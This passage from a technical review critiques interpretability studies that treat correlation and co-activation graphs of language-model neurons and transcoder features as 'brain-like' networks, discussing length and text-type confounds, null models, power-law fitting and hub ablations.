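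The January 2026 version adds a comparison with probes on the units' average activity. These reached an $R^2$ of 0.39 to 0.43, while probes on the correlations reached 0.85 to 0.91. With only the strongest 1% of connections, the correlation probes still scored above 0.6.

These are strong predictions on texts that the probes had not encountered in training. It is less clear what the probes relied on.

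### Whether the graph is richer than the activity

The correlations cannot contain more information than the activity, because they are computed from it. Zheng and colleagues compared two summaries of the same recording, the average activity and the correlation matrix. For GPT-2, the average activity has 768 numbers, one per unit. The correlation matrix has 589,824 entries, of which 294,528 are distinct after leaving out the diagonal and counting each pair once.

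Averaging also discards how units vary together. Suppose one unit has the values 1, −1, 1, −1 over four tokens in each of two texts. A second unit has the same values in the first text and the opposite values in the second. Both units average zero in both texts, so no probe on the averages could tell the texts apart, but the correlation between the units is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

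A fairer baseline would have the same second-order statistics, meaning averages of products of two units' values. The covariance matrix is the obvious choice. Its entry $c_{ij}$ is the average product of the two units' deviations from their means, and the correlation is simply

$$r_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_{ii}\,c_{jj}}}$$

The covariances include each unit's variance, so the correlations can be calculated from them. A flexible enough probe with enough training texts should score at least about as well on the covariances as on the correlations. A linear probe might do worse at first because a few units with enormous values would dominate, but dividing each unit by its typical spread over all the texts would largely fix that. If the scores were equal, the advantage of "topology" over "activity" would come from using pairwise statistics instead of averages, and wouldn't be evidence about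 network organization. A smaller test would add the 768 variances to the baseline.

Both probes can learn that a correlation between two particular units goes with high perplexity, because the linear probe has a separate weight for each pair of units and the graph neural network has a separate starting list for each unit. This is more specific than the overall shape of a graph, such as how many hubs or communities it has, which the word "topology" also suggests. The shape itself predicted little. In the first version, GPT-2's graphs had similar degree distributions and total connection strength for texts with very different perplexities, and the team had not yet identified any small-world structure or modularity that might matter.

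Another useful control would be to apply the same random rotation to every text's hidden states before computing the correlations. The study's units are residual coordinates, which have no special role in the architecture. If a probe did equally well after the rotation, its success would not depend on these particular units or on any hubs among them.

### Chance correlations and text length

A correlation over a limited number of tokens is partly chance. If two units are unrelated and their values at different tokens are independent, the correlation over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of about

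$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T-1}}$$

around zero. This is 0.06 for 256 tokens and 0.03 for 1,024. The GPT-2 texts averaged 676 tokens, which gives 0.04. With 294,528 pairs of units, some chance correlations will be much larger. In pure noise over 256 tokens, the strongest 1% of pairs would all have correlations above 0.16 or below −0.16, so a rule that keeps the strongest 1% always produces a graph.

Neighbouring tokens in real text often belong to the same phrase and topic, so they are not independent, which widens the chance spread. If each unit's value had a correlation of 0.5 with its value at the previous token, and this correlation halved with each additional token of distance, 256 tokens would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones. The chance spread would then be about 0.08.

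Random errors of this kind normally make prediction harder, but their size depends on the length of the text, so the matrix also contains information about length. Zheng and colleagues define a unit's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its correlations. In a layer of 768 unrelated units, the expected degree would be about 38 for a text of 256 tokens and 19 for one of 1,024.

Text length also limits the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. With two tokens, every unit either rises or falls from the first to the second, so every correlation is 1 or −1 and a single pattern describes the whole layer. With $T$ tokens there are at most $T-1$ patterns, because subtracting each unit's average removes one. A 256-token text gives a matrix of rank 255 at most, even though GPT-2 has 768 units. In a layer of 5,120 units, no text in the study was long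 enough for full rank, so one could usually calculate the exact number of tokens from the rank.

This matters because length can help predict perplexity. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict, since the model has little context for them, and they make up a larger share of a short text. A probe that recovered the length could therefore predict perplexity to some extent without any information about how the model processes language.

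Only the more flexible probes can use these two routes, because a linear probe can't compute a rank or add up absolute values. A linear probe could use another route, though. Suppose two units have unrelated values with a standard deviation of 1 at every token except the first, where both jump to 30. Their correlation would be about 0.78 over 256 tokens and about 0.47 over 1,024, because the one shared jump counts for less in a longer text. Such jumps are common at the first token, which the team's formula includes.

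Zheng and colleagues used texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and report no control for length, so it is unknown how much of the prediction comes from length. The weak relationship between total connection strength and perplexity in GPT-2 suggests that the simplest explanation based on length is not enough. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens would remove the problem.

### Recognizing the kind of text

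The team reports no control for the type of text either, and this omission may matter more. Repetitive or formulaic writing tends to have low perplexity, and different kinds of writing also activate different groups of units together. A probe could therefore recognize the kind of text and predict its typical perplexity.

The team's own results show that the matrices contain this information. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a linear probe on the correlations identified which of ten academic subjects a question came from, and did so 9.39% better on average than a probe on activity. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of specialized networks for different fields. The perplexity probe could also use subject information as a shortcut.

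An experiment on partly trained models supports the same conclusion. The team probed two Pythia models at different stages of training and found that the correlations could already partly predict perplexity after 8 of the 143,000 training steps. At that point, the average perplexity was about 43,000 in the smaller model and 29,000 in the larger one. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may first establish an informative topology and then build their language ability on it. A simpler explanation is that the correlations in a barely trained network mostly reflect its input text, and that its perplexity depends on which tokens the text contains.

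Zheng and colleagues gave the same texts to two models and trained a pair of graph neural networks to recognize which matrices came from the same text. On average, the correct match ranked above 87% to 92% of the others for models from different families, and above about 94% for copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points, compared with 50% by chance. The first version of their paper concludes that different models develop strikingly similar topologies. This seems at odds with the low similarity that *FNF* found between unrelated models, but text length and type could also account for part of the result.

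But the test only requires that both matrices identify the text. The two networks learn separately to read each model's matrix, so the graphs need not look alike. If the texts' lengths were spread evenly between 256 and 1,024 tokens, recovering each length to within 30 tokens would be enough to rank the correct partner above about 92% of the others. The revised version presents the method mainly as a fingerprint for detecting related models, which is a more modest use.

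One could test what the correlations add by predicting perplexity from text length and word frequencies, then measuring how much the prediction improves when the correlation matrix is added.

### The default network and a "STEM neuron"

Zheng and colleagues use "default network" for connections that are present whatever the model is reading. To compare the ten subjects, they averaged the matrices for all the questions in each subject and correlated the averages. Every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other, and each correlated below 0.95 with law.

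The name recalls the brain's default mode network, a set of regions more active at rest than during a task. The resemblance is loose, because a language model has no resting state and all of these graphs come from reading text. Fixed weights would also be expected to produce a stable pattern. If two columns of a layer's output matrix are similar, the two coordinates they write to tend to rise and fall together on any subject. Averaging over many questions then removes most of the chance differences between subjects. The high correlations show that much of the graph is independent of the subject, but not that it forms a system with its own function.

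The team also looked for single units with a specialized effect by fixing one unit at a time at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and counting how many answers changed. Fixing unit 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 3.57 times as many answers on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions as on social-science questions, and the team calls it a "STEM neuron".

This is an intervention, so it shows an effect on the output. However, Zheng and colleagues found the unit by searching through many, and the most extreme of many units will look specialized partly by luck. The effect would have to recur on new questions. It would also help to know the ratio for an average unit, because if the model is less certain of its answers in STEM subjects, almost any disturbance will change more answers there than in other subjects. Zheng and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

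### How the hubs were defined and switched off

A hub neuron in these studies is a unit with one of the highest degrees in its layer, typically in the top 1%. Guimerà and Amaral's definition instead compares a node with others in its own community. Degree in a correlation graph is also biased towards units in large groups of similar units.

In the first version, Zheng and colleagues set the highest-degree units of GPT-2 to zero, and perplexity rose by up to 263 times, far more than when they zeroed low-degree units. Qin and colleagues point out that perplexity is very sensitive to local disruption because it is the exponential of the average of $-\ln p_i$. A 263-fold rise means that average went up by about 5.6, which is still a severe decline in performance.

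The revised version extends the interventions to several benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It also tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text, on counting objects in computer-generated scenes from CLEVR. The interventions zeroed the 1% of units with the highest degree, the 1% with the highest activity, or a random 1%. Zeroing the highest-degree units reduced accuracy the most, and zeroing the most active units also reduced it far more than zeroing random ones.

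He, Zhuo and colleagues, including Zheng, found the same order in two other models, InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in a follow-up paper, *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (2026). The effect was largest at layer 11 in one model and at layer 0 in the other.

The comparison with highly active units makes this better evidence than a comparison with random units alone, because it suggests that degree captures something that average activation size does not. The hubs could still be supplying a constant value that later layers depend on. Replacing the hubs' values with their averages instead of zero would test this, as it would for the networks of Liu and colleagues, but Zheng and colleagues did not do so.

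He and colleagues also scaled the activity of a few hubs up and down. Performance fell about equally either way, which they take to mean that hubs work within a narrow range. The same result would occur if later layers relied on a fixed value.

### Why the same hubs recur

He and colleagues found that the same hubs appear for many inputs. Hubs in the graph of all tokens recurred more often than the most active units, and more often than hubs in graphs made from image tokens or text tokens alone. They conclude that processing is organized around persistent central units.

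Mixing image and text tokens could produce this result by itself. Units that generally have higher values on image tokens than on text tokens will all correlate with each other over the full sequence, even if they are unrelated within the image and within the text. The units with the largest difference would then be hubs for nearly every input. Recomputing the graph after subtracting each unit's average separately for image and text tokens would show whether the hubs remain.

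In text models, very large values at the first token could make the same hubs recur, and could also explain some of the recurring networks of Liu and colleagues. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found GPT-2's very large values only at the starting token, always in the same few coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the three leading coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. A jump at one token would hardly affect a unit's average size over hundreds of tokens, so a ranking by average activity could miss it.

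Only a few coordinates have massive values, so they could explain some hubs but probably not all, unless many other coordinates also have unusual values at the first token. Nobody has tested this on the hubs in these studies. The easiest test is to recompute the degrees without the first token. McClendon and colleagues found that three copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, had none of their three leading coordinates in common. Hubs that arise from massive values should therefore be stable across texts within one model but differ between copies.

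Comparing models would also help. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and then only in the final layers. If equally stable hubs appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, massive values would be an unlikely cause.

### Testing a single connection

He and colleagues then tested whether a strong connection matters in itself. In a strongly connected pair of units, they replaced one unit's activity with its partner's activity, with random values, or with the partner's activity multiplied by −1. The partner's activity did little harm, random values did moderate harm, and the reversed activity did the most. They conclude that the relation between the two units carries information.

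The same order follows from how much each replacement changes the unit's activity. Suppose both units have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The average squared change is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 with the partner's activity, 2 with unrelated values and 2(1 + 0.9) = 3.8 with the partner's activity multiplied by −1. Any unit that matters to the output, for whatever reason, would produce this order. Units in the same layer also have no direct path between them, so their correlation does not reflect a direct connection that the experiment could have cut.

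### Detecting hallucinations

As proofs of concept, Zheng and colleagues tried using the graphs to prune models and to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. To detect hallucinations, they trained a linear probe on the whole correlation matrix, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

He et al. repeated the idea with images and added text-only baselines. Each of their 2,110 examples paired a question about an image with an answer. The answers were split evenly between faithful and hallucinated, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

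| Information given to the probe | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.642 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Correlation graph | 0.789 | 0.910 | 0.908 |

Length alone was informative for two of the three models, so the concern about length is a practical one. The graphs did much better than either baseline. He et al. report each probe's best test score during training, which inflates the results, but probably not by enough to account for gaps of 13 to 26 percentage points.

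However, the baselines are weak. An average of word vectors ignores word order, and the hallucinated answers might have a recognizable style that a stronger classifier could detect without the image. The test also does not include a probe on the models' own activity. The result is good evidence that correlations contain information about whether an answer is faithful, beyond its length and choice of words. The graph would have to outperform a probe with equally detailed statistics of the units' activity to show that this information lies in the connections between them.

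## Small-world and hub claims for a graph of transcoder features

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, reports small-world structure and modularity, which Zheng and colleagues had not identified in their graphs. The paper, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers the two smallest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict the next token pushes a model towards a network organization that quantitatively parallels that of the cortex.

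Their nodes are transcoder features. A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate one MLP block using only a few active units at a time. Deng and Jin took theirs from a public collection that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe. These "skip transcoders" compute

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}x$$

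Here $x$ is the vector entering the MLP block and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the block's output. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activity of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, so nearly all features are inactive at any given token. $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ computes the part of the output that is a linear function of the input. Researchers use transcoders because a feature often responds to one recognizable thing, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated ones.

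Deng and Jin recorded 16,384 features per layer on one million tokens of educational web text and built a graph for each layer from features that were active together. They report four properties that neuroscientists have described in the cortex: small-world topology, communities, scale-free hubs, and a dissociation between structural and functional connectivity. The hubs and communities also had recognizable meanings related to word pieces, syntax, topics and word forms.

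The abstract gives no values for these four properties. It also doesn't state the co-activation threshold for an edge, which graph represented structure, or whether the analysis included a null model. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on applying network neuroscience to language models, argues that claims about small-world structure or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices" unless researchers declare such details.

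The only numerical finding in the abstract is a fractal exponent of about 1.35. To compute such an exponent, researchers usually cover the graph with as few groups of nodes as possible, where all nodes in a group are within a set distance of each other. An exponent of 1.35 means that doubling this distance divides the number of groups by about 2.5. Deng and Jin found this scaling only at distances below the diameter of a community. A graph with short paths has few such distances, so the exponent may have been fitted to only a few points.

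### Why correlation graphs cluster

A small-world graph needs high clustering, and correlations tend to supply it whatever the system. Suppose that A and B correlate at 0.8, and B and C also correlate at 0.8. Then A and C must correlate too, because

$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)} = 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$$

This has a geometric explanation. If we subtract each series' average and treat the result as a vector, the correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, they are at most about 74 degrees apart, so their correlation with each other is at least about 0.28. A graph that links all pairs with correlations above 0.25 must therefore link A and C. In a physical network, by contrast, A and C can both be wired to B without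 being wired to each other.

The rule constrains little when correlations are weak. If two of them are 0.3, the third can be as low as −0.82. But clustering can still rise, as a simulation in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš, 2012) showed. They wired 100 units at random, giving each pair a 10% chance of a connection. At every step, a unit's value depended on its own previous value, the previous values of the units wired to it, and noise. After 300 steps, they correlated the units and kept as many of the strongest correlations as there were connections in the wiring. The clustering coefficient was 0.108 in the wiring and 0.236 in the correlation graph, while the mean path length hardly changed (2.16 in the wiring and 2.31 in the correlation graph). The small-world ratio $S$ was therefore 2.04, even though the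 wiring was random.

With other settings, Hlinka and colleagues found values of $S$ in the hundreds, and the effect remained when they calculated the correlations exactly instead of estimating them from a limited recording. They concluded that small-world structure in a functional graph may reveal little about the system that produced it. In *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) likewise found that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random graphs. Partial correlation, which removes the influence of the other nodes from each pair, had the opposite bias.

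Co-activation is another source of clustering. If ten features are active on the same token, all 45 pairs among them co-activate, so every token adds a fully connected group to the counts. A graph of film actors has high clustering for the same reason, since everyone in a cast has worked with everyone else in it.

### What a null model should preserve

The random graphs in Humphries and Gurney's ratio match the real graph only in their number of nodes and edges. A stricter method rewires the real graph by repeatedly picking two edges, A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B, which keeps every node's degree the same. Hlinka and colleagues found that comparing their graphs with rewired ones weakened the small-world effect but didn't remove it. Rewiring breaks up the triangles that correlation produces, so it still underestimates how much clustering to expect.

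Zalesky and colleagues instead proposed generating random covariance matrices whose entries have a similar distribution to the observed ones, then turning each matrix into a graph with as many edges as the real one. These random graphs include the clustering that comes from using correlations, so comparing the real graph with them gave more conservative estimates of small-world structure.

A simpler alternative is to shuffle each unit's values separately and recompute the correlations. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, compared a version of this method with rewired graphs and random covariance matrices. They used correlations in grey-matter volume among 90 brain regions, for 31 healthy young people and 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia. Both groups had small-world networks under all three null models, but the choice of null changed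 the size of the effect and, in denser graphs, the direction of the differences between the groups. Hosseini and Kesler considered none of the three perfect. Random covariance matrices, for example, make a network's relative path length look too short.

Another weakness of null models that treat the units as independent is that data from a randomly wired system would also differ from them. Such a difference therefore shows only that the units are related in some way. Hlinka and colleagues left the design of a suitable null model as an open problem, because the size of the bias depends on wiring that researchers usually cannot observe.

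For co-activation, the randomization can preserve more of the data. The data form a table with a row for each feature, a column for each token, and a 1 wherever a feature is active. Suppose that, of tokens 1 and 2, feature A is active only on token 1 and feature B only on token 2. Swapping them so that A is active on token 2 and B on token 1 changes neither how often each feature is active nor how many features are active on each token. Many such swaps randomize which features are active together, but each token still creates a fully connected group of features. If the real graph were no more clustered than the randomized ones, its small-world structure would need no further explanation.

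### How many edges are chance

Thresholds matter because a graph of 16,384 features has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2, or about 134 million, possible edges. If all the features were independent and researchers drew an edge whenever a pair's co-activation was significant at p = 0.001, about 134,000 pairs would pass by chance. That is about 16 edges per feature, enough to connect practically all the features in the layer by short paths.

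The same number of chance edges would make up about 1% of a graph with 10 million edges, but two-thirds of one with 200,000. The strictest common correction divides the desired error rate by the number of pairs. To keep the chance of even one false edge below 5%, each pair would need a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Brain researchers sometimes accept the risk of false connections because they have little data. *Sex-Specific Neural Networks of Cued Threat Conditioning*, for example, studied groups of three or four animals. It used p < 0.05 without correction and acknowledged that many of the connections might be false. With three animals, even a correlation of 0.99 was not significant.

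A million tokens create the opposite problem, because an edge can be significant yet too weak to matter. If tokens were independent, a correlation of about 0.003 would be significant at p = 0.001. Tokens from the same document are also related, which makes the usual p-values too small. If two rare features are each active on 100 of the million tokens, they would coincide 0.01 times on average by chance. Two coincidences would then look highly significant, even if both came from one repeated sentence.

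Keeping a fixed share of the strongest edges makes graphs easier to compare, but the share affects the result. In simulations by Hlinka and colleagues, $S$ generally rose as they kept fewer edges. A small-world claim is therefore more convincing if it holds against a suitable null over a range of thresholds.

### Frequent features and large communities

Frequently active features tend to become hubs because they have more chances to coincide with others. If feature $i$ is active on a share $f_i$ of $N$ tokens, and feature $j$ on a share $f_j$, they will coincide on about $N f_i f_j$ tokens even if they are independent. Suppose an edge requires ten coincidences in a million tokens. A feature active on 10% of tokens is expected to reach ten with any feature active on at least 0.01%, while a feature active on 0.1% of tokens is expected to reach ten only with features active on at least 1%. The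 first feature could have thousands of neighbours even if it is independent of all of them.

One remedy is to compare each count with the number expected from the two features' frequencies, as Shilov and colleagues do. This removes the direct effect of frequency, but frequent features still provide more evidence. Suppose two features coincide twice as often as expected in a million tokens. If each is active on 1% of tokens, the count is 200 instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. If each is active on 0.1%, the count is 2 instead of 1, which happens by chance about a quarter of the time. A significance threshold would therefore detect more of the frequent features' real associations.

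Correlation introduces a different bias, favouring pairs of features with similar frequencies. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens cannot correlate above 0.095 with one active on 10%, even if the rarer feature is never active without the other, so a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude that pair.

Degree also depends on the size of a node's community. Suppose a layer has 500 features for slight variations in numerals and 20 for legal terms, and each feature is linked to all the others in its own group. The numeral features have 499 edges each and the legal ones have 19, so ranking by degree would make the numeral features hubs, although none of them connects to anything outside its group. Jonathan Power and colleagues raised this problem for brain networks in 2013. A large brain region contains many voxels with similar signals, so each voxel has a high degree. They recommended looking for nodes that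 link several communities instead. The number of numeral features in a transcoder depends partly on how many features the researchers gave the transcoder in total, so a hub in one transcoder might be an ordinary node in another.

### Why a straight line is not enough

A graph is scale-free if the share of nodes with degree $k$ follows a power law:

$$p(k) \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is often between 2 and 3. If it is 2.5, nodes of degree $2k$ are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes of degree $k$, for any $k$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p(k) = -\alpha \ln k + \text{constant}$, so a power law forms a straight line on a log-log plot.

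Distributions other than power laws can also look straight on a log-log plot. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can give the wrong exponent even when the data do follow a power law. When they fitted a line to the histogram of 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, the estimate was 1.5, with a stated uncertainty of 0.1.

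Clauset and colleagues recommend first estimating the degree $k_{\min}$ above which the power law holds. For whole numbers, the exponent is then approximately

$$\hat{\alpha} \simeq 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{k_i}{k_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

where the sum covers the $n$ nodes with degree $k_{\min}$ or more. The next step is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and measure how far each strays from a power law. They reject the power law if no more than 10% of the artificial sets stray as far as the real data. If it survives, they compare its fit with those of alternatives such as the log-normal.

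*Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied tests of this kind to nearly 1,000 data sets. Only 4% met its strongest criteria for a scale-free network, while 52% met only the weakest. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argue that real data shouldn't be expected to follow a pure power law. Their definition allows deviations that leave the tail exponent unchanged, and under it scale-free networks are not so rare. Anyone who claims to have found scale-free hubs therefore needs to specify both the definition and the test.

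Researchers also disagree about whether brain networks are scale-free. *A Hybrid CPU-GPU Accelerated Framework for Fast Mapping* reports a power law for networks of voxels, but the exponent ranged from 2.16 to 4.16 depending on the threshold. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* instead reports a power law with an exponential cut-off, which allows some well-connected regions but no enormous hubs. *A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks* notes evidence for both forms and favours the cut-off. If brain networks do have a cut-off, a language model with scale-free hubs would differ from them.

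Feature frequencies alone can produce a power law in a co-activation graph. Suppose the features are independent, the share of features with frequency above $f$ is proportional to $f^{-\beta}$, and an edge requires $c$ co-activations. Ignoring random variation in the counts, feature $i$ has an edge to every feature with frequency above $c/(N f_i)$, so its degree is proportional to $f_i^{\beta}$. The share of features with degree above $k$ is then proportional to $1/k$, so $p(k) \propto k^{-2}$ for any $\beta$. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so features that track particular words could easily create scale-free hubs in this way.

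### Edges without connections

Features in the same layer, like the units in Zheng and colleagues' graphs, have no direct connections to each other, so a path between them in a co-activation graph is not a route for information. Brain researchers face a similar difficulty with correlations, and *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* avoids path-based measures of a node's importance for this reason. Short paths between Gemma's features are therefore weak evidence that the model can combine their information efficiently.

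The dissociation between structure and function is also harder to interpret because the features in a layer have no direct connections. Researchers must define structure in some other way, perhaps by the similarity of the features' weights. A parallel with the cortex would require the structural graph to predict the functional one to a similar degree in both systems. A mismatch between the graphs is not enough, because two unrelated matrices would also show one.

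### How the transcoder shapes the graph

For each layer, McDougall and colleagues released transcoders with about 16,000 or 256,000 features, trained to have about 10 or 100 of them active per token. The number of active features greatly affects the graph, because 10 form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Over a million tokens, the average pair among 16,384 features would co-activate about 0.3 times in the sparser transcoder and 37 times in the denser one. It is not known which transcoder Deng and Jin used.

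Training also penalized features that are active very often. These features are the most likely to be hubs, so the penalty affects the tail of the degree distribution. The skip connection bypasses the features, so the graph leaves out some of the block's linear computation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single hidden neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, one of the models Deng and Jin studied, neuron features made up 5.9% of all features but 57.9% of activations.

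These figures imply that an average neuron feature was active about 22 times as often as an average feature of any other kind. If all features activated independently, pairs of neuron features would account for about a third of co-activations, despite being only 0.35% of all pairs. Many of the hubs in such a graph could therefore be copies of Gemma's most active neurons. Neuron features also become more common in later layers, so a trend across layers in the graph could reflect their growing share of features.

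The other features are less stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. With about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the rest. Retraining could therefore change many of the graph's nodes. The share of neuron features also depended on the transcoder's size, falling from about a quarter with 32,000 features to about 1% with a million.

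The other features can still be meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. But a replacement model built from the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, matched the original model's predictions better than one built from transcoders. Some of what transcoders represent may therefore matter little to the model's output. Building the same graph from hidden neurons, and from several transcoders with different random starting points, would show which properties belong to Gemma and which come from the transcoder.

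### What would support "brain-like"

The claim that Gemma resembles the cortex combines several smaller claims, and they need different comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Activations exchanged between tokens | Feature frequencies and active features per token | Features associate beyond what these numbers produce |
| Random covariance matrices | Overall distribution of covariances | Clustering exceeds what correlation produces |
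| Rewired graphs | Degree of every feature | Clustering does not follow from the degrees alone |
| The same text with its tokens shuffled | Token frequencies | The structure depends on word order |
| An untrained model | Architecture and text | Training changes the structure |
| A graph of words that occur together | Text | The model adds structure of its own |
| Other complex systems | Size and density of the graph | The resemblance is specific to brains |

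The untrained model is especially important because Deng and Jin attribute the organization to training. It also partly addresses the problem that Hlinka and colleagues left open, because researchers can easily give a language model random wiring and record it again, which they can't do with a brain. The untrained model would need its own transcoder, since the existing ones approximate trained MLP blocks. If its graph had the same four properties, next-token prediction could not be the reason for them.

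Comparisons with other systems matter because the four properties also occur outside brains. Food webs and actor collaborations, for example, met Humphries and Gurney's small-world criterion. The ratio used in that criterion tends to be higher for larger graphs, so comparing 16,384 features with a few hundred brain regions would be misleading unless the graphs were matched for size and density. Calling Gemma's graph "brain-like" would be informative if the same analysis showed it to be closer to the cortex than to a food web or a word graph.

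Interventions can test whether groups of co-active features affect a model's output. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), another paper with Deng as first author, identified groups of sparse autoencoder features for concepts and for relations between them. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders but reconstruct a model's activity instead of imitating an MLP block. Manipulating a concept group and a relation group together changed the model's output in line with both. This supports a causal role for those groups, which a small-world ratio or a degree distribution cannot establish.

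## Neuron communities found by activity and by effect on the prediction

Two studies from 2026 divide a model's hidden neurons into groups that can span many layers, without deciding in advance what any group should do. Yu and colleagues group neurons that are active on the same texts, while Shilov and colleagues group neurons that affect the same predictions. An active neuron may have little effect on the model's prediction, so the two methods can produce very different groups.

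The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, took the 50 most active neurons for each class of image and linked two neurons according to how often both exceeded their own averages on that class. They rebuilt the graph at 20 points during training and found that modularity mostly rose with accuracy. In the second layer of a network for handwritten digits, one version of modularity had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy. With random labels, which the network could hardly learn, the correlation was −0.70 in the first layer and 0.36 in the second. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, so this is weak evidence that communities make a network accurate. They did not ablate the communities.

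### Dividing neurons and texts together

Yu and colleagues took their texts from Infinity-Instruct, a collection of prompts labelled with the abilities they require. They chose 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They found the groups without using the labels, from 7,000 of the 8,400 texts, and kept the rest for testing. They converted the average size of each neuron's activity on a text to a z-score $A_{ij}$, the number of standard deviations by which neuron $i$'s activity on text $j$ is above or below its average over all the texts.

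A module consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. The "activation modularity" is the average z-score over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k}\sum_{j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k|\,|S_k|}$$

It is high if neurons are unusually active on their own module's texts. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the modularity $Q$ of a graph.

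Maximizing $\xi$ alone can produce one huge module and several tiny ones, so Yu and colleagues multiply it by a balance score. For $K$ modules, this is the harmonic mean of their sizes, where the size of a module is its number of neurons times its number of texts:

$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B$$

A harmonic mean depends most on its smallest values. Suppose we divide ten neurons and ten texts into two modules, and measure a module's size as its number of neurons times its number of texts. An equal split gives two modules of size 25 and a balance score of 25. If one module gets nine neurons and nine texts, the sizes are 81 and 1, and the balance score is just under 2. The uneven split would need almost 13 times the activation modularity to reach the same total.

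Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the team's algorithm, IterD, improves a single division step by step. It starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest $\mathcal{L}$, keeping the texts fixed. It then does the same for each text, keeping the neurons fixed, and repeats both steps until a full round changes nothing. No single move can improve the final division, though a better division may exist.

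The team applied IterD and five standard clustering methods to three Qwen2.5 models, dividing each model into 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten modules. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a classifier predicted a text's category from the modules' activity.

| Method | Objective $\mathcal{L}$ (millions) | Activation modularity $\xi$ | Balance $B$ (millions) | Category accuracy |
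|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 25.2 | 0.702 | 35.9 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.522 | 32.3 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 13.1 | 0.639 | 20.6 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 12.5 | 0.624 | 20.1 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 9.8 | 0.518 | 18.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 0.384 | 3.4 | 61.4% |

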